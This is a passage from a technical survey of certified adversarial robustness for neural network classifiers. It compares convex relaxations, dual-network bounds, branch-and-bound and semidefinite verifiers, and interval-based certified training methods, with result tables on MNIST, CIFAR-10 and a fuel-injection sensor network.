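| PGD-trained MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 36–44% |
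| PGD-trained MLP-B | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% | 36–45% |
| PGD-trained MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 18–26% |
| PGD-trained MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% | 14–20% |
| Normal MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 35–40% |
| Normal MLP-B | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 18–37% |
| Normal MLP-B | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% | 3–27% |
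| Dual-trained MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 28% |
| Dual-trained MLP-B | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 78% |
| Dual-trained MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 95% |
| Dual-trained MLP-B | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% | 90% |

For the PGD-trained MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the exact LP certifies 975 more images per 10,000 than the fixed-slope bound does, and the mixed-integer verifier certifies another 2,722. The exact LP therefore closes at most about a quarter of the gap between the number of images the fixed-slope bound certifies and the number that are robust, and less than a fifth if most of the images that timed out are robust.

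The sources of looseness are easier to separate in MLP-A because it has only one hidden layer, so Algorithm 1's activation bounds are already exact. The 7.36 points between the fixed-slope bound and the exact LP therefore come entirely from the slopes. The exact LP is at least another 29 points from the true value, so the triangle relaxation loosens the bound far more than the fixed slopes do in this network.

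For the dual-trained networks at ε = 0.1, the exact LP again closes only about a quarter of the gap, but the gap is less than four points wide. At ε = 0.3 it closes 6.68 of 7.00 points, so nearly all the looseness there comes from the shortcuts that make the bound fast, and almost none from the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues conclude that the exact LP does not significantly narrow the gap. This is fair for networks trained without the bound, but too strong for the dual-trained networks at ε = 0.2 and above. They acknowledge the large relative improvement there, but argue that it amounts to only 4 to 7 percentage points and is of little use when the networks are so inaccurate. The network trained at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of the test images without any attack.

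The comparison with the exact values may have the same mismatch over pixel values as Tjeng and colleagues' study. If the mixed-integer runs allowed only valid images while the linear programs covered the whole ball, the table overstates how much the triangle relaxation loosens the bound.

### Certified radius

A second experiment separates the effect of the slopes from that of the activation bounds in deeper networks. For ten images per network, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify and the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. The table gives mean values for five of their networks. Robust training used ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10.

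| Network | Training | Fixed-slope | LP for the margin only | Exact LP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | dual | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
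| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | dual | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 |

In the nine-layer network, solving the final program exactly raises the certified radius by 6%. Replacing the activation bounds as well raises it by another 30%. The activation bounds matter more because errors in ℓ and u accumulate over the layers, whereas the final program is solved only once. Replacing the activation bounds also has the larger effect in the small convolutional networks trained without the bound, but the difference is smaller.

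Even so, the exact LP closes only 7% to 15% of the gap between the fixed-slope radius and PGD's radius in these five rows. The true radius lies between the exact LP's radius and PGD's, so part of the gap may exist because PGD missed closer adversarial examples. The worst case in the study was a normally trained deep convolutional network, where PGD's radius was seven times the fixed-slope radius and five times the exact LP's.

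These figures are too coarse to show small differences. To save time, Salman and colleagues stopped both linear-programming searches once the steps were below 5% of the fixed-slope radius. In 12 of the 27 MNIST rows, the margin-only LP's mean radius is 5% above the fixed-slope mean, to within rounding, which suggests the step size determined the result. The step size probably also explains why the two linear programs tie for the dual-trained MNIST network. For one untrained CIFAR-10 network, the margin-only LP gives a smaller radius than the fixed-slope bound, which would be impossible with exact searches.

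For the dual-trained networks, the gap between the PGD and certified results looks larger when measured by radius than by error. On MNIST, PGD's radius is about one and a half times the certified radius, although the PGD and certified errors at ε = 0.1 are only a few points apart. This is probably because the radius search goes well beyond the ε the network was trained for. The network's average certified radius is 0.153, and in Tjeng and colleagues' network of the same architecture, also trained for 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply just above 0.102.

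### Networks trained on the bound

Wong and Kolter found that the bound nearly matches the linear program after robust training. They support this with plots for the convolutional MNIST network but give no summary numbers. They compare the bound only with the linear program, so the comparison does not measure the looseness from relaxing the ReLUs to triangles. If the linear program used the activation bounds from Algorithm 1, the comparison measures only the looseness from the slopes used in the final bound.

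In their HAR results, the certified error stayed within 0.6 points of the error under attack at every ε. However, that network has only one hidden layer, so its activation bounds add no looseness. Salman and colleagues' MLP-B has two hidden layers, and at ε = 0.3 its fixed-slope result is 7 points above the true error. The tightness on HAR therefore may not carry over to deeper networks.

Tjeng and colleagues' exact errors for the convolutional MNIST networks imply that the bound certifies 98.5% of the robust images at ε = 0.1 and 74% at ε = 0.4. It certifies at most 44% for the PGD-trained MLP-B at ε = 0.1.

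The amount of search the exact verifier needed also indicates how tight the linear program is. At ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored a median of zero search nodes per image and an average of 1.91, and it never ran out of time. For at least half of the images, the activation bounds and the solver's initial processing solved the verification problem before any branching. The activation bounds came from interval arithmetic and, for units that interval arithmetic could not prove stable, from linear programs.

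An ablation test shows how much the activation bounds contributed. Tjeng and colleagues recomputed the bounds as if the input could be any image, and restricted the input to the ball only afterwards. The verification question was the same, but the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, the median number of nodes rose from 0 to 65, and about 0.5% of the images now timed out.

### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

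The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU as a function of the single number ẑ. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax it as a function of all the values that enter the unit. They still treat one unit at a time, but describe the convex hull of

```
z = max{wᵀv + b, 0}     with     L_i ≤ v_i ≤ U_i  for every input v_i.
```

The two lower constraints are the same as in the triangle. The single upper line gives way to a family of upper bounds. Let lo_i be the end of the interval for v_i that makes w_i v_i smallest, and hi_i the other end. For a set I of inputs, let r(I) be the value of ẑ when the inputs in I are at lo and all the others are at hi. Every choice of I and one further input j with r(I) ≥ 0 and r(I ∪ {j}) < 0 gives the inequality

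```
z  ≤  Σ_{i in I} w_i (v_i − lo_i)  +  r(I) · (v_j − lo_j)/(hi_j − lo_j).
```

The network worked by hand shows the gain. Its units receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the true maximum of z_p + z_q is 2. For unit p the formula gives two inequalities, z_p ≤ 1 + x₁ and z_p ≤ 1 + x₂. The upper edge of the triangle, z_p ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is just their average and therefore weaker. Unit q likewise satisfies z_q ≤ 1 + x₁ and z_q ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities that contain x₂ gives

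```
z_p + z_q  ≤  (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂)  =  2,
```

which is exact. The triangles gave 3 and the semidefinite program 2.41.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the advantage can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1. Then ẑ and the true output are both 0. The triangle allows any output from 0 to n/2, while the new inequalities allow only 0.

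A unit with 20 inputs can have up to about 1.8 million of these inequalities. A solver can start with only a few, solve the program, and look for an inequality that the solution violates. To find the most violated one, it sorts the inputs by how far they have moved from lo towards hi, and adds them to I in that order until the next one would make r(I) negative. That next input is j. A refined version of the search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

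Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a linear-programming verifier and a fast propagation method on this relaxation. In their experiments, even the propagation method certified more than the exact LP over triangles did.

### Relaxing several units together

Relaxing each unit together with its inputs does not tighten the bound for the two-unit network with margin m + z_a − z_b. Both units have the single input s, so the new relaxation is the triangle again and the bound stays at m − 1/2. The outputs z_a and z_b are always equal, but a relaxation that treats the units separately omits this constraint. Relaxing the pair (z_a, z_b) jointly as functions of s includes it and gives the true minimum m.

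Semidefinite programs also handle units jointly, through the products of their values, but they don't capture every relation between units. The basic program replaces numbers with vectors and has a fixed unit vector e. Taking s to be a unit vector perpendicular to e, with z_a = 0 and z_b = (s + e)/2, satisfies all its constraints and again gives a margin of m − 1/2.

Semidefinite programs are still slow. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines all rival classes in one program, where earlier methods solved one per class. It also removes units that are always active or always inactive, and adds further quadratic constraints. On the MNIST network 9×200, trained on PGD attacks and tested at ε = 0.015, the method certified 71 of 100 images and took about 84 minutes per image on a 64-core machine. An earlier semidefinite method that decomposes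 the problem by layers certified 56 and took 15 minutes per image. On a smaller network, the new method was slower and certified 25 of 96 images, compared with 41 for the earlier method. Boyer and colleagues attribute part of such losses to removing the always-active units, which weakens some constraints.

The new method is most useful when there are many classes. For a network with 100 classes, it took 35 minutes per image, while the layer-based method took 20 hours on the only image tested. The activation bounds still come from α,β-CROWN, the fast verifier that won the 2025 competition.

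### Branching, and where verification stands

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-unit network, the cases can be s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. Once ℓ and u are recomputed for each case, both units are active in one and inactive in the other, so no triangles remain and the bound is m in both cases. A network with many unstable units may need a huge number of splits, and each case needs its own bound.

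Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that fast linear bounds scale to networks with millions of units, while conventional semidefinite programs become impractical above about 10,000 units. They add that branching and extra linear constraints can greatly tighten the linear bounds when perturbations are small, but help less as the perturbation ball grows, because more units become unstable and the relaxation loosens.

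Chiu and colleagues' own method combines the two approaches for Euclidean balls, which linear bounds handle particularly poorly. The input ball enters J exactly, through the dual norm, but the activation bounds then describe the first hidden layer by a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and the linear bounds on the ReLUs must hold out to those corners. Chiu and colleagues require the bounds to hold only on the part of the box that the ball can reach through the layer's weights. Enforcing this exactly would need a large semidefinite constraint, so they replace it with a simpler sufficient condition that a graphics card can check quickly.

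The table shows the share of images certified on four networks trained without any certified bound. α-CROWN is CROWN with optimised slopes, β-CROWN adds branching, and BICCOS adds extra linear constraints called cutting planes. Methods with branching had 150 seconds per image. The last column is the share of images on which PGD found no adversarial example, and no method can certify a larger share.

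| Network | Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | New method | New method with branching | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 25% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

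On the PGD-trained MNIST network, a better relaxation without branching took about 4 seconds per image and certified 90.5%, while β-CROWN used nearly all of its 150 seconds and certified 2.5%. The gain is likely to be smaller for the ℓ∞ ball, which is already a box. All four networks are small by current standards. On both CIFAR-10 networks, about 14% of the images have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.

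## Why training moved to looser bounds

In late 2018, researchers found that interval propagation trained better networks than the dual network at large ε, even though its bounds are far looser on ordinary networks. This was surprising because a tighter bound certifies more images when the network is fixed. The leading certified training methods have been built on intervals ever since.

### Training on intervals

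Gowal and colleagues kept the form of Wong and Kolter's robust loss but replaced J with margins from interval propagation. They folded the objective c into the last linear layer so that they could bound each margin directly instead of bounding the two logits separately. They also added the ordinary loss with a weight κ, which they lowered from 1 to 1/2 during training while raising ε from zero. The final training ε was often larger than the test ε.

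Networks tend to appear most robust when evaluated with the bound they were trained on. Gowal and colleagues therefore used a mixed-integer solver to evaluate both their own networks and retrained versions of Wong and colleagues' networks, falling back on a linear program after ten minutes.

| Data set | ε | Dual-trained: test error | Dual-trained: certified error | Interval-trained: test error | Interval-trained: certified error |
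|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training cut the certified error by more than two thirds and the test error by even more. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the two methods tied, and the ResNet that Wong and colleagues had published did better than both, with a certified error of 46.11%.

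An extra training loss and a difference in network size complicate this comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked Gowal and colleagues about the 67.96% network and reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that it needed an extra loss on PGD attacks. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, still well below 79.21%. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with up to 230,000 hidden units using interval bounds, but could not scale dual training beyond 47,000.

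Their two smaller architectures are the same as Wong and colleagues' small and large ones, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table combines Wong and colleagues' published certified errors with those that Zhang and colleagues measured for interval training. Each figure was computed with the same bound used to train the network, without an exact verifier.

| Data set | ε | Small, dual | Small, interval | Large, dual | Large, interval |
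|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4.99% | 3.60% | 3.67% | 3.20% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 43.10% | 13.99% | 45.66% | 9.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 52.75% | 57.94% | 46.59% | 56.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.25% | 73.04% | 83.43% | 73.58% |

For networks of equal size, dual training is 5 to 10 points better than interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and clearly worse in both large-ε rows. The ordinary loss in the interval recipe doesn't explain this pattern. Interval training without that loss still had a certified error of 14.42% for the small MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and 53.86% for the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

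### Looseness depends on the network

Interval training makes interval bounds tight, but not other bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with interval bounds for ε = 0.3. Its certified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the fixed-slope bound. For a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the figures were 73.34%, 82.68% and 91.44%.

The fixed slope's lower line is probably part of the reason, because it allows negative ReLU outputs that intervals rule out, as in the network bounded by hand. The dual network makes up for some of this looseness by accounting for how units depend on each other, but interval training does not optimize a network to make that dependence useful.

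Each training method can find networks on which its own bound is good, so the puzzle is only why interval training finds more accurate networks at large ε.

### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are difficult to use at the start of training, when the network has not yet adapted and the bounds are so loose that the loss gives little useful direction. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with CROWN-IBP, which computes ℓ and u for every hidden unit by interval propagation, then runs a single CROWN backward pass from the margins. Almost all the computation in Algorithm 1 goes into bounding hidden units, so skipping those backward passes greatly reduces the computation. The remaining pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class.

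The training loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds,

```
(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound),
```

which is itself a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. For large ε, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so training finishes on intervals alone. By then the two bounds nearly coincide on the training images.

With the largest architecture, the best certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 8.47% with plain interval training to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it fell from 70.81% to 66.94%. Training was also more reliable across smaller architectures, some of which converged poorly with interval training alone.

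For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β = 1 throughout training because linear bounds had done better than interval bounds in that setting. Their largest network had a certified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for the best interval-trained network of the same size. Wong and colleagues' ResNet had about the same certified error, 46.11%, but its test error was about three points higher. The tighter bound was therefore worth keeping to the end of training at small ε, whereas at large ε it helped mainly in the early stages.

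### Cost

One explanation for the success of intervals is that they are fast to compute. For the small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass over the data for ordinary training, 3.5 for interval training, 8.5 for adversarial training and about two minutes for dual training with 50 random projections. The speed of interval training let them use larger batches, search more settings and train larger networks, including one with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. That network's certified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

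Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 passes over the data on 32 Google TPU cores, in batches of 1,024 images. Wong and colleagues' ResNet took 28 minutes per pass on their hardware, so 3,200 passes would have taken about two months.

Dual training's computational demands must account for some of the published differences, but it also performs worse at large ε on small networks that it can handle easily. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five relaxations on the same networks, including DeepZ, which gives the fixed-slope bound without random projections. Training with intervals gave better results than training with DeepZ on all six combinations of data set and architecture. The ranking also held under changes of initialisation, learning rate and optimiser in a subset of the experiments.

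### Regularisation

Wong and colleagues had already described their networks as over-regularised. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ in J is a plausible cause because it penalises the weights more as ε grows. Zhang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they trained a four-layer MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. Under dual training, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed low. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations over-regularise a network at large ε.

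The ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ term can't be the whole reason, since interval propagation has a penalty of the same kind that is at least as large. In a network with one hidden layer whose units are all active over the ball, the two penalties are

```
dual network:           ε ‖ W_1ᵀ W_2ᵀ c ‖₁
interval propagation:   ε ‖ |W_1|ᵀ |W_2ᵀ c| ‖₁
```

and the second is never smaller. If two active units both pass on the input s and the margin is their difference, the dual penalty is zero because the contributions cancel, while the interval penalty is 2ε.

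Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) give the opposite account in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, describing interval training as the method that regularises severely. They suspect that this helps at large ε, where many units would otherwise be unstable, and that tighter relaxations regularise too little there. They worked with DeepPoly, which chooses its slopes differently from the dual network, so each account could be right about its own method. But weights would also shrink and errors rise if the optimiser were stuck for some other reason.

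### Jumps and bumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues looked for that other reason in the shape of the loss. They first proved that if one relaxation is tighter than another on every network, the best network it can certify is at least as good. A perfect optimiser would therefore never do worse with the tighter one. Hybrid boxes, which use intervals at unstable units but treat stable units exactly, are always at least as tight as intervals. Training with them still gave worse results, so the optimiser must be missing better solutions. (The theorem doesn't apply to the dual network, since the fixed-slope bound is sometimes looser than intervals.)

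They identified two properties that could mislead gradient descent. One is discontinuity. Let s lie between −1 and 1, and let a network with one weight w compute

```
max{s + w, 0} + 1.
```

For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval propagation finds it. CROWN also gives 1 when w ≤ 0, where it sets α = 0, but for positive w it sets α = 1 and its bound is only w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop.

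With the fixed slope, J is continuous in the weights, so it has no such jumps. Jovanović and colleagues proved the same for DeepZ. In this example, the slope is (1 + w)/2 and the bound is (1 + w²)/2, which is smooth in w. Discontinuity therefore can't explain why dual training performs poorly.

Sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the network's weights, can explain why looser bounds work better in training. Suppose the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient. Interval propagation only adds, scales and clips, so its bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The Wong–Kolter relaxation also uses the slope u/(u−ℓ), where ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. This slope is a ratio of two functions of δ, and every later layer combines many such ratios with different denominators. For a network with five linear layers of 100 units,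 the polynomials in the final ratio could have a degree of up to 5.4 billion. The true degree may be far lower, but such functions can have many local optima.

The one-weight example shows a mild version of this. The curve (1 + w²)/2 is lowest at w = 0, so raising the bound pushes w towards 1 if it starts positive and towards −1 if it starts negative. The starting sign of w therefore determines whether the unit ends up always active or always inactive. The interval bound is flat, so it doesn't push w in either direction.

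The table compares the properties with results for convolutional networks. Tightness is the area under a curve that plots the share of images certified against ε, measured on one ordinary MNIST network. The other figures are certified errors at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε = 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Highly sensitive | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
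|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | no | 13.2% | 48.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid boxes | 1.76 | no | no | 16.3% | 52.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | no | yes | 24.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| DeepZ (fixed slope) | 3.00 | yes | yes | 30.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 29.8% | 68.5% | 76.6% | out of memory |

Of the five relaxations, only intervals are both continuous and insensitive, and they have the lowest error in every column. This is a correlation, because the relaxations differ in many ways, and the ranking of the other four varies by data set. Plots of individual bounds add some direct evidence. In one random network, gradient ascent on DeepZ's bound got stuck at a poor local maximum, while ascent on the looser interval bound reached a higher value.

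Jovanović and colleagues also tested discontinuity by deliberately varying it. They widened the intervals before each ReLU, in one version by a fixed amount ω and in others by an amount between 0 and ω that jumps as the interval's limits move. The jumping versions are always tighter. With ω = 2 on MNIST, certified error was 26.6% for the fixed version, 21.7% for a version with few jumps, and 75.1% for one with 300 times as many jumps. Enough jumps can therefore outweigh an advantage in tightness, at least in this artificial setting. No comparable experiment supports the case for sensitivity, the only one of the two properties that applies to the dual network.

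Repairing the relaxations did not help much either. Jovanović and colleagues tried many combinations of upper and lower bounding lines, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed interval bounds.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, one can keep the tight bound and smooth the loss. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at weights θ with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution centered at θ, with standard deviation σ. The averaged loss has no jumps, and its narrow dips are shallower. σ must be large enough to remove the bad local minima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

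The average takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, so PGPE and RGS estimate its gradient. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of randomly perturbed weights, θ + e and θ − e, and moves θ towards those with lower loss. It needs no derivatives, but some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards, even though the networks had only a few thousand weights. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights. This only doubles the computation needed for training, but it does not reproduce the gradient of the average exactly when the loss has jumps.

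They tested this mainly with DeepPoly, whose bounds equal CROWN's, and certified all networks afterwards with the same branch-and-bound verifier. These are the certified errors for networks with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights:

| Data set | ε | Intervals, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 8.77% | 9.96% | 12.98% | 8.47% |
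| MNIST | 0.3 | 22.77% | 33.31% | 26.00% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.31% | 63.28% | 65.91% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.28% | 77.03% | 78.25% | 77.81% |

With ordinary gradients, interval training gives the lowest error in every row, even though the verifier no longer gives it an advantage. Switching to PGPE makes DeepPoly the best in every row, partly because PGPE makes interval training worse. Across both methods, intervals with ordinary gradients still give the best result at both large values of ε, while DeepPoly's tight bounds with PGPE smoothing give the lowest error in the other two rows.

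RGS made larger networks possible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network had a certified error of 54.64% with interval training, 46.84% with DeepPoly and 45.09% with DeepPoly and smoothing. Most of the improvement came from the tighter bound rather than from smoothing. The best competing method, which combines intervals with attacks, had 46.19% on the same architecture. On a wider version the gap was larger, with 40.66% for smoothed DeepPoly and 43.64% for the competitor.

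At 8/255, the same approach, smoothed DeepPoly, did worse than plain intervals, with a certified error of 74.75% on the five-layer network compared with 70.88%. Starting from weights already trained on intervals lowered the error to 70.75%, slightly better than intervals alone but worse than the best combined method's 70.38%.

Tighter bounds do help, then, when networks are the same size and ε is small, but in practice the sizes are rarely equal. DeepPoly requires too much computation for the seven-layer network with 17 million weights on which researchers usually compare methods. On that network, the combined method reaches 36.76% at ε = 2/255. The experiments also do not test the dual network's own slopes. The dual network's loss is already continuous, so smoothing could only help with sensitivity.

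### Combining attacks with intervals

Current methods no longer insist on a valid upper bound on the training loss. They mix it with the loss at an adversarial example, which is a lower bound, and leave the proof to a verifier that runs after training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls such losses expressive if one parameter α can move them continuously from pure adversarial training (α = 0) to pure interval training (α = 1). (This α is a weight on losses and has nothing to do with the lower slope.)

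The method MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

```
(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds).
```

CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins and then computes the loss. SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it, with a radius that is a fraction of ε. The smaller box keeps the intervals narrow, but it doesn't cover the whole ball, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust across the ball.

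The resulting networks are harder to verify than those trained purely on intervals. That has become acceptable because branch-and-bound verifiers are much better than in 2018. Gowal and colleagues already found that using a stronger verifier after training made a difference at small ε. Their CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 had a certified error of 55.88% with intervals and 49.98% with the exact solver, whereas at 8/255 the two differed by only half a percentage point. Linear bounds with carefully chosen slopes therefore remain important, but mostly in the verifier.

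At 2/255, the gains since 2018 have been large. Certified accuracy rose from 53.89% for Wong and colleagues' ResNet to 63.24% for MTL-IBP, and test error fell from 31.72% to 21.18%. Progress at 8/255 has been much slower. CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.06% in 2019, and Balauca and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which MTL-IBP improved on well-tuned interval training by only 0.13 points.

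The loss of ordinary accuracy remains the main drawback. De Palma tries to reduce it by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture but was trained only against attacks, so it is more accurate but hard to certify. An extra loss term pulls the student's last hidden activations towards the teacher's. This term blends the student's activations under attack with their interval bounds, because the aim is to match the teacher over the whole ball. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness, and the students are far easier to certify than their teachers.

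### Comparing single results

Every method in this family has settings that trade test error against certified error, yet papers usually report one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this can make a method look better merely because its authors preferred a different trade-off. Most papers also don't disclose what the settings were tuned for.

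Kaulen and colleagues instead search automatically for each method's Pareto front, the settings where neither error can fall without the other rising. The search covers general settings such as the learning rate as well as the method's own parameters, with the same budget for every method. They guide the search with a fast incomplete verifier because running branch and bound on every candidate would take too long.

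For most methods the search found settings that beat the published ones on both errors, so the originals had been poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it did so for both SABR and MTL-IBP, so 36.76% is probably no longer the lowest certified error. With every method properly tuned, the progress of recent years looked smaller than it had in the papers, particularly at larger ε. No method was best everywhere. SABR tended to do better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where the guarantees were strongest.

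Kaulen and colleagues compare only interval-based methods, but their criticism also applies to the 2018 results that turned the field towards intervals. Gowal and colleagues credited part of their success to extensive tuning. Dual training took about 34 times as long per pass on the small MNIST network, so nobody could have tuned it as thoroughly. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap at 8/255, which was about 6 points without the extra attack loss. It is much less likely to have closed the gap on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where dual training had more than three times the certified error of interval training.

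## Other properties, other input sets and rounding errors

The dual network can prove more than that a label stays the same inside an ℓ∞ ball, and only its two ends need to change. The vector c at the start selects the quantity to bound, which can be any linear function of the outputs. At the other end, the input set enters J only through −xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁. For any closed and bounded set S of inputs, the corresponding term is

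```
−h(ν̂_1),     where h(v) = max { vᵀz : z in S }.
```

The function h is called the support function of S. For example, if each input coordinate has its own radius ε_j, the term ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ becomes Σ ε_j|ν̂_{1,j}|. Restricting the ball to pixel values between 0 and 1 also gives a box, so the method can exclude the impossible images that Wong and Kolter's version includes. The activation bounds must also hold on S, so Algorithm 1 needs the same change.

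### A guaranteed range for a fuel sensor

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a network that estimates how much fuel an engine has injected. Its inputs are a series of readings from one physical sensor, each of which may be off by 1%, and a single reading from another, which may be off by 0.1%. The network has to fit on an engine controller, so it has only one hidden layer of 32 units.

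When the network outputs a single number, c = 1 gives a lower limit L and c = −1 gives an upper limit U. The squared distance from the true value y is largest at one end of the interval [L, U], so max{(L − y)², (U − y)²} bounds the worst-case loss and can serve as the training loss. This bound doesn't require Theorem 2, which does not cover squared error.

The table gives mean relative errors on 1,000 test examples. The network is small enough for a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact worst case.

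| Training | No noise | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust loss | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Robust loss for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Robust training cut the worst case by almost two thirds and made the dual bound nearly exact, but the standard network is still more accurate under random noise. Wong and colleagues concede that a fuel sensor may never encounter worst-case noise, so robust training is useful only if one needs a guaranteed limit.

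For the last row, they applied the ordinary loss to all the data and the robust loss only to examples with at least 60% of the maximum fuel quantity, where accuracy matters most. In that range, the network's error is 3% without noise and provably at most 10.69% with it. The corresponding figures for the standard network are 2.7% and 17.78%.

These guarantees are averages over the test set, so the error on a single reading can be larger. For a new reading, L and U bound how far noise can have moved the estimate, but not its distance from the true quantity.

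### Choosing which mistakes matter

For a classifier, some rival classes matter more than others. Mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one is usually worse than the reverse. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, assign a cost C_{jt} to each change from true class j to rival t and train on the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty,

```
log( 1 + Σ_{t ≠ j} C_{jt} exp(−J_t) ).
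```

If every cost is 1, this is the robust cross-entropy loss. A rival class with cost 0 drops out of the loss, so the network need not use capacity to resist it.

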